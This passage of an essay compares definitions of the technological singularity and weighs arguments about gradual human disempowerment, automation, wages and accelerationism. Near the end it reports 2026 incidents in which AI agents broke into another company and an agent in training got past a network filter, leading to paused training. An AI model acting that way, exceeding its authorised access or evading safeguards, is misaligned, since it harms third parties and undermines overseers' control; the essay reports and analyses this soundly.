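|---|---|---|---|---|---|
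| Mathematical | Any quantity A | Size feeding back strongly into the speed of growth | t*, from the equation | The equation leaves people out | A is still finite at t* |
| Vinge | Intelligence beyond the human level | Competition for better automation | 2005 to 2030 | Perhaps not | Computers stop improving too early, or people accurately forecast life among superhuman minds |
| Good | Machines' skill at designing machines | Each machine designing a better one | Probably before 2001 | Yes, if the machines are docile | Machines out-design people, but each round takes longer or gains less |
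| Kurzweil | Computing power and, through it, human intelligence | Better tools and commercial competition | 2045 | Yes, merged with machines | No merger by 2045 |
| Land | Technology and capital as one process | Commerce and industry exciting each other | 2012 at first, later none | No | Growth keeps accelerating and people keep directing it |
| West | Cities, their output and their use of resources | Gains from size | One for each cycle of innovation | Yes, until growth breaks down | The gains fade as cities grow |
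| Shalizi | Industry, markets and bureaucracies | New technology and the systems' drive to expand | Over by the end of 1918 | Yes, with little control over the systems | People in 1750 foresaw the world of 1918 |
| Davis | The power of corporations | Belief that general AI is inevitable | None | Mainly the companies' owners | Voters gain control over AI companies while the belief spreads |

A mind can survive without remaining an agent. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He imagined minds of roughly human ability living on as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. These minds might be the closest thing left to people, but they would not make any decisions.

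### Five cases

The Industrial Revolution is a matter of record. The other four cases are imaginary and need some details:

- In the boom, output grows by a steady 30 per cent a year. Robots and AI systems do most jobs as well as a skilled person but no better, and people own them, direct them and can switch them off.
- In the slow economy, output grows by 3 per cent a year, although AI systems that designed their own successors now surpass everyone at every intellectual task.
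- In the automated economy, firms run by software trade with one another, and their growth rate rises every decade. No person owns them, works for them or buys from them, and none of the software is cleverer than a good manager.
- In the collapse, output and resource use grow by 3 per cent a year until the soil and water that farming depends on give out.

| Case | Mathematical | Vinge | Good | Kurzweil | Land | West | Shalizi |
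|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | no | no | no | no | under way | no | yes |
| Boom with people in charge | no | no | no | no | no | no | partly |
| Superintelligence in a slow economy | not in output | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Automated firms without people | not necessarily | no | no | no | yes | no | partly |
| Steady growth, then collapse | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

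Davis is missing from this table because his subject is what companies say about the future. They could tell his kind of story about any of the imaginary cases except perhaps the collapse.

The critics disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi considers it the singularity, while West counts an industrial revolution among the innovations that postpone one. Land would see his process already at work in the period, since, as Epoch Magazine explains, he treats the trade, empire and finance of ordinary histories as surface effects of a deeper runaway. Although the period was hard to foresee, Vinge's definition excludes it because he requires superhuman intelligence. Without that, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The end date is also uncertain. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* puts it in 1918, while DeLong divides the history since 1750 into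 two stages, the second lasting from 1870 to 2010.

The boom meets the economists' threshold for explosive growth, but it does not fully count as a singularity in any of these senses. It has much of the upheaval on Shalizi's list, but not the inhuman systems that escape their members' control. If the growth rate climbed instead of staying at 30 per cent, the boom could become a singularity in the mathematical sense even if no one lost control of anything.

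A superintelligence could exist in a slowly growing economy for a while. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each round mainly requires training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires new factories. If better software alone were enough for an intelligence explosion, AI could pass the human level before anyone started building an extra factory. It is much more doubtful that growth would stay slow, because owners would have strong reasons to put such a machine to work. Growth would stay slow only if governments restricted the machine or some physical task held up everything else.

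The automated economy is the reverse case. Its machines are individually unremarkable, so it fits neither Good's nor Vinge's definition, but people have lost everything Land said they would lose. An e-flux essay describes this part of Land's vision, in which capital can eventually discard the human as "mere drag". The firms' accelerating growth could still follow a double exponential, which has no finite-time singularity.

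The collapse is not a singularity in any of the senses, though it may be the worst of the five cases for the people in it. Kurzweil himself gives an example of ordinary exponential growth causing a collapse. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he tells a version of the pond story from *The Limits to Growth* in which the owner goes on holiday and returns to a covered lake and dead fish. He uses the story to teach people to expect exponential change. He dismisses the worry that longer lives would exhaust the world's resources, because he expects nanotechnology to create wealth on a similar scale. That may be right, but it is a prediction about nanotechnology and doesn't follow from the exponential curve.

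### Where the word changes meaning

Some arguments about the singularity seem sound only because a word changes meaning partway through. Someone might argue, for example, that AI systems are improving very fast on benchmarks, so they are becoming autonomous, and therefore capital will soon run itself.

The first step is already overstated. A widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be unable to keep learning on the job, or to learn from a few examples as people do.

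The word "autonomous" then changes meaning. Engineers call an AI agent autonomous if it can work for hours without help, while Land calls capital autonomous if it no longer serves human purposes. An agent can work unsupervised and still serve human purposes, just as a night watchman with no supervisor still works for whoever pays him. Reaching Land's conclusion would require evidence about who owns the machines, who can switch them off and who receives the income, none of which benchmarks measure.

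Growth can be dangerous even if it can't continue forever. The Black Death couldn't infect more people than there were, but it still killed at least a third of Europe's population. Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Any of these could stop progress well short of the best possible intelligence, but whether people could manage the result depends on how far above the human level the ceiling is.

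Ordinary growth figures can mislead in a similar way. World output growth of about 3 per cent rules out explosive growth this year, but not Good's intelligence explosion, as the case of the slow economy shows. People could also lose influence gradually while growth stayed at 3 per cent.

The argument that people came through the last singularity and so will come through the next uses the word in two senses. The last singularity is Shalizi's, in the nineteenth century, when machines needed people to design them, mind them and buy what they made. The next is Good's, and the earlier experience is a weak guide to its most important part, which is that machines would design their own successors.

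Vinge's sense causes trouble when people treat the future as unknowable and then describe it. In an online discussion of his idea, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether people could understand posthumans, the minds that would come after us. Hal Finney began by comparing the gap between posthumans and humans to the gap between humans and insects, which suggests that trying to understand posthumans is hopeless. Someone who accepts that conclusion can't then predict that posthumans will crush us like insects or look after us. But the premise is probably too strong. Yudkowsky's example for this school is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know its next move, you would have to play as well as it did, but a weak player could still predict that it would beat him, and for some purposes that prediction is the one that matters.

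People who reject the whole subject can make the same kind of mistake. Yudkowsky describes readers who finish a newspaper article believing only that some "crazy nerds" expect something huge to happen, and who dismiss the idea as a religion. Land's date of 2012 proved wrong, which is a reason to distrust his dates but has no bearing on whether machines can improve machines.

### Speed and harm

Kurzweil calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", so his definition leaves open whether the change does harm, even though he personally expects people to gain power over their fates. Speed and harm can combine in all four ways:

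| | Mostly benign | Pernicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Rising crop yields on existing farmland | Leaded petrol |
| Explosive | American penicillin production in the 1940s | Equatorial Guinea's oil boom |

Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead stopped engines from knocking. For decades, the lead also damaged the brains of children who breathed the exhaust. American penicillin production, by contrast, rose about eightyfold between 1943 and 1944 and saved many lives.

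Equatorial Guinea is an example of rapid growth in a whole economy, though a very small one. After oil companies began large-scale production there in the mid-1990s, output grew more than tenfold in about a decade. Most people stayed poor, while the president's family became extremely rich and the oil money helped to keep him in power. This harm came from how the money was used. A different government could have spent it on schools and clinics, so the speed of growth did not determine the outcome.

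Spike Art Magazine treats techno-capital as a whole as gradual and pernicious. It argues that people are already subjugated, "not as some Big Bang of singularity" but through a "creeping erosion" of human intellect and an absolute lack of labour protection. It compares this with the "boring dystopia" described by Mark Fisher, who belonged to the Warwick group with Land. The claim about labour protection is exaggerated, since most rich countries have minimum wages and limits on working hours. But the magazine is right that the harm Land's critics fear can occur before any explosion.

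### The time left to correct mistakes

The speed of a process affects how much harm builds up before anyone can stop it, though not whether the process is harmful. Suppose damage grows in proportion to output, and ten years pass between the first signs of trouble and an effective law. By then, yearly damage is 1.2 times as large if output grows at 2 per cent a year, and nearly 14 times as large if it grows at 30 per cent. If the law took only one year, damage would rise by 30 per cent even in the faster economy. The danger therefore depends on how fast the process grows relative to how fast people respond, and a faster response helps as much as slower growth.

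Ord expects a self-improvement loop to make that comparison worse for AI, because it would probably speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's understanding of what is happening. Larger jumps between models would also deprive people of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A leading company would also pull further ahead of its rivals. If its research ran ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would be missing two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

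AI might also speed up the response, for instance by finding flaws in other AI systems. If every part of society ran ten times as fast, there would be as much time to think about each advance as before. But some corrections would stay slow however capable the machines became. Children would still take eighteen years to grow up, elections would still be years apart, and a drug trial would still need ten years to show the effects of ten years of treatment.

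Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month, and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. Both would give people more time, and the case for them doesn't depend on a finite-time singularity. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, but he thought people were still free to choose the starting conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. A very fast process makes this difficult because people have to make their corrections before they have seen what goes wrong.

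A slow process gives people time to respond to harm, but they may not use it. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made a lead additive for petrol. Fifty years later companies were still selling leaded petrol in most of the world, and Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so in 2021.

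## The argument that people lose control and then lose out

Governments did eventually ban leaded petrol. The children it harmed had parents who voted, paid taxes and did work that firms needed, so politicians had reasons to listen to them. Several writers fear that AI will remove those reasons. Their argument needs neither a finite-time singularity nor an ecological limit, and it could hold at almost any speed of growth. It has five premises:

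1. Competition rewards firms and states that expand, whether or not the expansion makes anyone better off.
2. People have shared in growth because firms and states needed their labour, taxes and consent.
3. Automation removes that need.
4. Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.
5. No competitor can afford to hold back, because its rivals would overtake it.

If all five are true, people lose their influence over the economy and the state, and later their income, their freedom and perhaps their lives. Nobody has to plan this, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could happen even if each AI system does what its owner asks. Techno-capital would then be pernicious in the strict sense, because the harm would come from its normal operation.

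### What competition selects for

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander describes a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they earn nothing again. In traps like this, competitors sacrifice something they value to get ahead, but lose the advantage once everyone does the same. Alexander calls such traps Moloch, after the god to whom people are said to have sacrificed their children.

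Real people are less selfish than these farmers. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. A farmer on the lake who cares 5 per cent as much about his neighbours' losses as about his own would count the damage to them as about $50. That would be enough to make him keep a $50 filter, but he would still switch off a $300 one, so problems that are expensive to fix need rules.

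Alexander thinks four things have kept these races from reaching their end point: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Even a slave owner has to let his slaves eat and sleep if he wants them to work. New technology can weaken such limits, for example by replacing workers with robots that don't need sleep. Alexander accepts much of Land's picture of a process that nobody steers, but he wants people to defeat it and hopes a superintelligence with human values will do so.

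In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on friendship, art and play, while others spend everything on earning and copying themselves. This second group multiplies faster and eventually owns nearly everything. In a darker version, minds replace their own faculties with specialised modules bought from others, until the economy is full of advanced technology but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, could reliably prevent this. A dictator would be a poor substitute because he would still have to compete with the generals and officials who could replace him.

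How soon the workaholics own most of the wealth depends on how much faster their wealth grows than everyone else's. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of all wealth. If their wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3, they need about 475 years to own half. If the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, they need 62 years. This kind of selection is therefore a distant worry at ordinary growth rates but becomes fairly urgent if growth is explosive.

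Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies selection to companies. He supposes that AI systems can be made to pursue any goals their engineers choose and that governments leave markets alone. Companies grow mainly out of retained earnings, the output left after wages, payments to owners, wear and taxes. If two firms each produce 100, pay 60 in wages and lose 20 to wear and taxes, each has 20 left. A firm with no shareholders can invest all 20, twice as much as a firm that pays its shareholders 10.

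Pueyo therefore expects ownerless firms to take over. He predicts that wages will fall to what keeps workers alive, or to nothing, and that firms will mostly buy investment goods from one another. He compares people who live on such firms' profits to parasites, which in nature survive only by breeding very fast. He expects owners and senior managers to lose along with everyone else, and he finds this hopeful because it gives the powerful a reason to help change the system while they still can.

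Actual companies don't compete quite like this. The economist Alex Coad surveyed the research on company growth in 2009 and found that a firm's growth in one year predicts little about its growth in the next, so selection has few lasting differences in growth to act on. In Denmark, foundations with no owners control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, yet companies of this kind haven't driven others out of business. An ownerless firm also needs a founder, and founders usually want a return. The claim that competition hurts firms with costs their rivals avoid is much better established, and the later premises depend only on it.

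### Why people have shared in growth

Kulveit's group distinguishes explicit ways of making institutions serve people, such as voting, striking and boycotting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't function without them. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy. They can spend because they work, and pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, though some official measures have fallen by several points since 2000. A coffee chain serves people because they have money, and they have money because other firms need their labour. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

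States depend on people too. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers granted rights because they needed taxes and soldiers. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, during a war for which it had conscripted more than two million of them. Even a dictator depends on police, who can refuse his orders.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits, or can remove the organisations from power. Drago and Laine also credit wealth and the moral changes of the Enlightenment with improving how states treat their citizens, but they think readers underrate incentives.

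History supports this only in part, because being needed helps people only if they can also leave, organise or vote. Slave plantations depended on their workers and gave them almost nothing. After the Black Death made workers scarce, wages rose in western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe responded over the following centuries by tightening serfdom.

Pensioners are the opposite case. They do little paid work and don't fight in wars, but rich countries spend about 8 per cent of output on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has had an electorate where almost nobody works.

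### Work that machines can do

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. People using a calculator still had to know what to calculate. Kulveit's group thinks AI may break this pattern by competing with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including any new kinds that appear.

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace a company's employees from the bottom of the hierarchy up, which they call pyramid replacement. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than a junior employee and costs $10,000 a year. In their scenario, most firms first stop hiring graduates, then lay off junior staff in the next recession, and later find that managers slow the machines down. Finally, some boards replace the chief executive with AI. They call this last step the most speculative, and they expect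 manual jobs to last longer because robotics lags behind.

Economists have a standard reply, the theory of comparative advantage. Even if machines did everything better than people, the machines' time would be limited, so it would be most profitable to use them where their advantage over people was greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but it guarantees only a job, not a living wage. An employer who can rent a machine for $10,000 a year won't pay a person more than that for the same work.

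People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Parents, for example, will probably want human teachers however good the software gets. Drago and Laine reply that parents would still need money to pay for a teacher, and that a state with no use for educated workers has no economic reason to fund schools. Their reply works only if parents have lost both their own money and their influence over the state.

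### A smaller share of a larger income

What happens to wages as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means that machines replace workers fairly easily. A simple formula with that elasticity gives output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = (0.4√K + 0.6√L)²

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1 and labour's share is 60 per cent. If capital per worker then rises a hundredfold, the bracket becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6, so output is 4.6², or about 21. Labour's share, which is its part of the bracket, falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13 per cent. But wages rise from 0.6 to 13 per cent of 21, or about 2.8, which is 4.6 times as high as before.

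The next table shows the effect of the same hundredfold rise in capital at other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Labour's share | Wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 99% | 2.7 times | down 97% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 13% | 4.6 times | 46 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 41 times | 1.5% | unchanged | 100 times |

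Workers are better off with 13 per cent of output at an elasticity of 2 than with 99 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. A falling share therefore doesn't harm workers in itself, so the argument needs another premise to show harm.

People could lose out if wages fall in absolute terms. Wages never fall in the table because its formula stays fixed while capital grows, but automation changes the formula by moving tasks from people to machines. If labour's weight dropped from 0.6 to 0.02 and capital's rose to 0.98, the hundredfold rise in capital would multiply output by 96, and wages would fall by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues show a path, based on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, on which wages rise for years and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages early on would not rule out a bad outcome later.

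Another is that essentials become more expensive. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that people can't eat a share of online services. If firms bid for the same land and energy that people need for food, a tiny share might buy very little. Suppose that land rents in the example rise 21-fold, in line with output. A worker whose wage has risen 4.6-fold can then rent only about a fifth as much land as before.

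Finally, people might become richer but lose influence over the economy, which Kulveit's group calls relative disempowerment. Output, health and entertainment improve, but decisions about what to build increasingly serve AI systems or whoever commands them. The group considers being unable to direct resources an enormous loss, even if nobody's standard of living falls. It uses "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people can't secure basic needs in an apparently rich economy.

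The debate over *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, is mostly about who owns the machines. The title alludes to Thomas Piketty, who warned in 2013 that wealth would concentrate because the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will be right about a future in which machines can fully replace people. As long as capital needs workers, adding more of it raises wages and lowers the return on each machine, which limits how much richer owners can get than everyone else. If machines can replace workers entirely, the return doesn't fall, so those who save the most and invest best own a growing share of everything. Trammell and Patel recommend steep taxes on capital, coordinated between countries because capital can move.

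Past data don't show machines replacing people so easily. In 2022, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues pooled more than 3,000 estimates of the elasticity and got about 0.3 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Trammell and Patel can answer that these estimates describe tractors and lathes, not machines that can do any job. Their forecast also depends on rich families and funds continuing to save for generations instead of spending their money or giving it away.

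Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) to the assumption that people will still control the machines and that property rights will hold. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of part of *The Intelligence Curse*, is likewise concerned mainly with humanity's collective position rather than inequality between people. Losing control seems the deeper problem, because a tax can correct an unequal distribution among people only if people still run the state that collects it.

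### Ownership and redistribution

People could stay rich without working if they owned the machines. If, in the example with an elasticity of 2, a public fund held a quarter of all capital and divided its income equally among workers, each would receive 7.7 times the original wage from the fund, plus a wage 4.6 times the original. There is a precedent in Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But broad ownership would start from a low base, since the less wealthy half of American households own about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve.

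Redistribution would also take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. Paying everyone today's wage would take 60 per cent of today's output, but only about 3 per cent of an output 21 times as large. Drago and Laine object that a state which taxes AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that don't. But a burden of 3 per cent would disadvantage a state only slightly, and the kind of selection Bostrom describes would take a long time to have an effect. The objection is stronger early on, when output has grown little and many people have already lost their jobs.

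Governments can also agree not to undercut one another, though such agreements are fragile. In 2021 more than 130 countries accepted a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted companies based in the United States from its main provisions.

Kulveit's group has a subtler objection, that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it instead taxes AI companies and sends citizens a monthly payment, they depend on it more than it depends on them. Their security then rests on politics just as automation weakens their political position. A fund that citizens own outright would help. A government could still confiscate it, but that is harder than cutting a benefit.

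### Governments that don't need their citizens

Some governments already live largely on income that their citizens don't produce, usually from oil. Drago and Laine compare a future state that lives on AI revenue to these governments, which political scientists call rentier states. Their phrase "intelligence curse" echoes the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to serve their people poorly.

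Equatorial Guinea, whose oil boom mostly enriched the president's family, fits the comparison, but Oman doesn't. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare the two countries. Both received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines anywhere. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

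Eibl and Hertog trace such differences to the threats that rulers face. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a communist-led rebellion, and used schools and clinics to win people over. Oman shows that a state can treat its people well without needing their taxes, but perhaps only because the ruler feared them. Kulveit's group expects AI to weaken that fear, since automated surveillance could detect a revolt early and automated weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Future rulers might then have no need to win people over with schools and clinics.

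Norway takes about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, yet it remains one of the best-governed countries in the world. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, so voters could decide what happened to the money. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The share from one source is a useful warning sign, but Norway's case suggests that the strength of institutions when the money arrives matters more.

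So the order of events matters. If people build strong institutions and broad ownership while employers still need workers, they have a good chance of keeping both. Drago and Laine therefore want developers to build AI that assists workers before AI that replaces them, to put AI under the control of individual users, and to strengthen democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI-enabled attacks, because fear of them strengthens the case for concentrating power.

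Culture could make this harder. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that need hosts. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, which limited the damage, but AI systems could keep such an ideology alive without human believers. Their example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in an unrelated model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it shows a pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily. Such patterns could in time influence what voters believe and want.

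Democratic control also takes time. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* (2005) that people can't speed up democracy the way they speed up production. Citizens have to form opinions, parties have to turn them into programmes, and parliaments have to bargain. This takes longer as societies become more diverse and their problems more complex, while technology shortens the time before the situation changes again. Rosa calls this mismatch desynchronisation. Politicians react to events, and decisions move to faster bodies such as central banks, courts and markets. Like Land, he thinks the time to decide is shrinking, but he regards this as a loss for democracy rather than a sign of progress.

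Legislatures can act quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2 trillion coronavirus relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The parties broadly agreed on what to do, the danger was obvious, and almost nobody profited from delay. None of these conditions would hold in gradual disempowerment, because each step would look like a sensible saving and the firms that gained from it would have money to spend on lobbying.

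### Whether anyone can hold back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because millions of newly unemployed people could still vote, and might vote to tax or ban the systems that replaced them. Firms would also lose customers, and some investors would stop funding new data centres. Kulveit's group can answer that a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't, so the outcome depends on whether competitors can stop together.

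People have sometimes agreed to limits that bind everyone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those gases with countries that stayed out, so staying out brought no advantage, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Agreement was easier because a few large companies made most of the gases and substitutes were being developed. Few companies can train a leading AI system either, but AI has no substitute that replaces human labour as cheaply.

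In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Although researchers were competing for discoveries, they largely complied, and they resumed after agreeing on safety rules in 1975. Pueyo cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nobody knew how to write such rules for AI. The European Union has since passed an AI law that regulates particular uses and risks but doesn't limit how much human work machines may replace.

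Events in 2026 partly tested the fifth premise, that no competitor can hold back. In February Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Even a company known for its caution had adopted the premise as part of its policy.

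OpenAI's conduct later in the year counts against the premise. In July a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models and their use of tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

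Its rivals did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although Anthropic had itself suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. A leading company can therefore pause during a race, but this one had strong reasons to, since its agents had attacked another company and a US senator had opened an inquiry. Such a pause also responds to systems that disobey their makers, whereas disempowerment could come from systems that work exactly as their buyers wish. No laboratory has stopped selling those on the grounds that they replace workers.

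Some heads of AI laboratories have asked for something closer to the fish farmers' solution. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to bring in outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival laboratory, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

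A binding rule would have to come from governments, and the US government has so far declined to impose one. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) describes the president's position in late September. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce, on internal controls and outside auditors. On 5 October current and recently departed employees of the laboratories testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks, but a city can do little about a race between companies that operate worldwide. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place.

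## The arguments that the process is good or should continue

If a technology would save lives, pausing it lets people die. The investor Marc Andreessen makes this argument about AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z. He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that an earlier AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The charge depends on the assumption that techno-capital does people more good than harm. Some other defenders of techno-capital don't think it should be judged by whether it benefits people.

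### Two centuries of longer and richer lives

The record behind Andreessen's optimism is impressive.

| | Around 1820 | 1990 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | about 76% | 43% | 10% (2025) |
| Children who die before the age of five | about 43% | 9% | 3.7% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years | 64 years | 73 years (2024) |

The modern figures come from the World Bank and the United Nations, while the early ones are reconstructions with wide margins of error. The poverty lines also differ, since the economic historian Michail Moatsos priced a minimal diet, shelter and heating for 1820, whereas the World Bank now counts people who live on less than $3 a day. But no plausible correction would reverse the trend. About 800 million people are extremely poor today, roughly as many as in 1820, while the number of people above that level has grown to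 more than seven billion.

Alluding to Land, Andreessen calls the combination of markets and innovation the techno-capital machine. Fortune (2023) quotes his belief that it "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Land thinks the process uses people for a while, but Andreessen insists that the machine works for us. Andreessen's best evidence is William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions created. Rivals copied the inventions and prices fell, so customers got nearly all the rest.

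Markets don't deserve all the credit for the technological victories Andreessen lists, which include the Green Revolution, the Internet and vaccines. Foundations and governments paid for the new wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, the US Defense Department paid for the network that grew into the Internet, and a charity paid for the first polio vaccine. The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest came from vaccines, insecticides and other measures that even poor countries could adopt. The Consilience Project, which criticises the belief that private start-ups drive history, argues that society has to give technology some direction, and Andreessen's own examples support that argument.

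A more serious problem is that the whole record comes from a time when firms needed people's labour and paid for it. The Bengal famine of 1943 shows what can happen when wages no longer buy enough food. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below its recent average, yet around three million people died because wartime inflation raised the price of rice much faster than the wages of rural labourers. Historians still dispute the size of the harvest, but Sen's general point that more food helps only those who can get it still stands.

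Some gains reach people without jobs. A measles vaccine costs so little that governments and charities buy it for children who will never pay them back. A study led by the World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in fifty years. If AI made most medicines that cheap, people without wages could benefit too, as long as someone with money still cared enough to buy the medicines for them.

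### What thermodynamics favours

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and argues from physics rather than from the human record. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", asks readers to have faith in a process of adaptation whose limit is the "technocapital singularity". He argues that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into waste heat. Life does this by copying itself, intelligence by finding new sources of energy, and capitalism by steering resources to organisations that use them well. Verdon concludes that the universe favours futures with more intelligence and more energy use, and that people should help bring them about.

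The principle, dissipative adaptation, comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy a process produces, roughly how far it spreads energy out, and k is a constant. As a process produces more entropy, the odds of it running backwards fall exponentially. For example, hot coffee cools, but nobody ever sees the room heat it up again.

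But the formula compares a process with its own reverse, and Jezos needs to compare one future with another. England's formula for that comparison also includes how easily matter can reach each outcome. A diamond, for example, would release energy by turning into graphite, but at room temperature the change is too slow to notice. Intelligence also doesn't rise with the amount of energy released. A burning log gives off about 3,000 times as much heat per kilogram as a person.

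Even if physics favoured intelligence, it wouldn't follow that people should help. Jezos gets from the physical claim to the moral one by speaking of the "will of the universe". One reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor's facts about nitrogen may all be correct, but they give him no reason to let her die.

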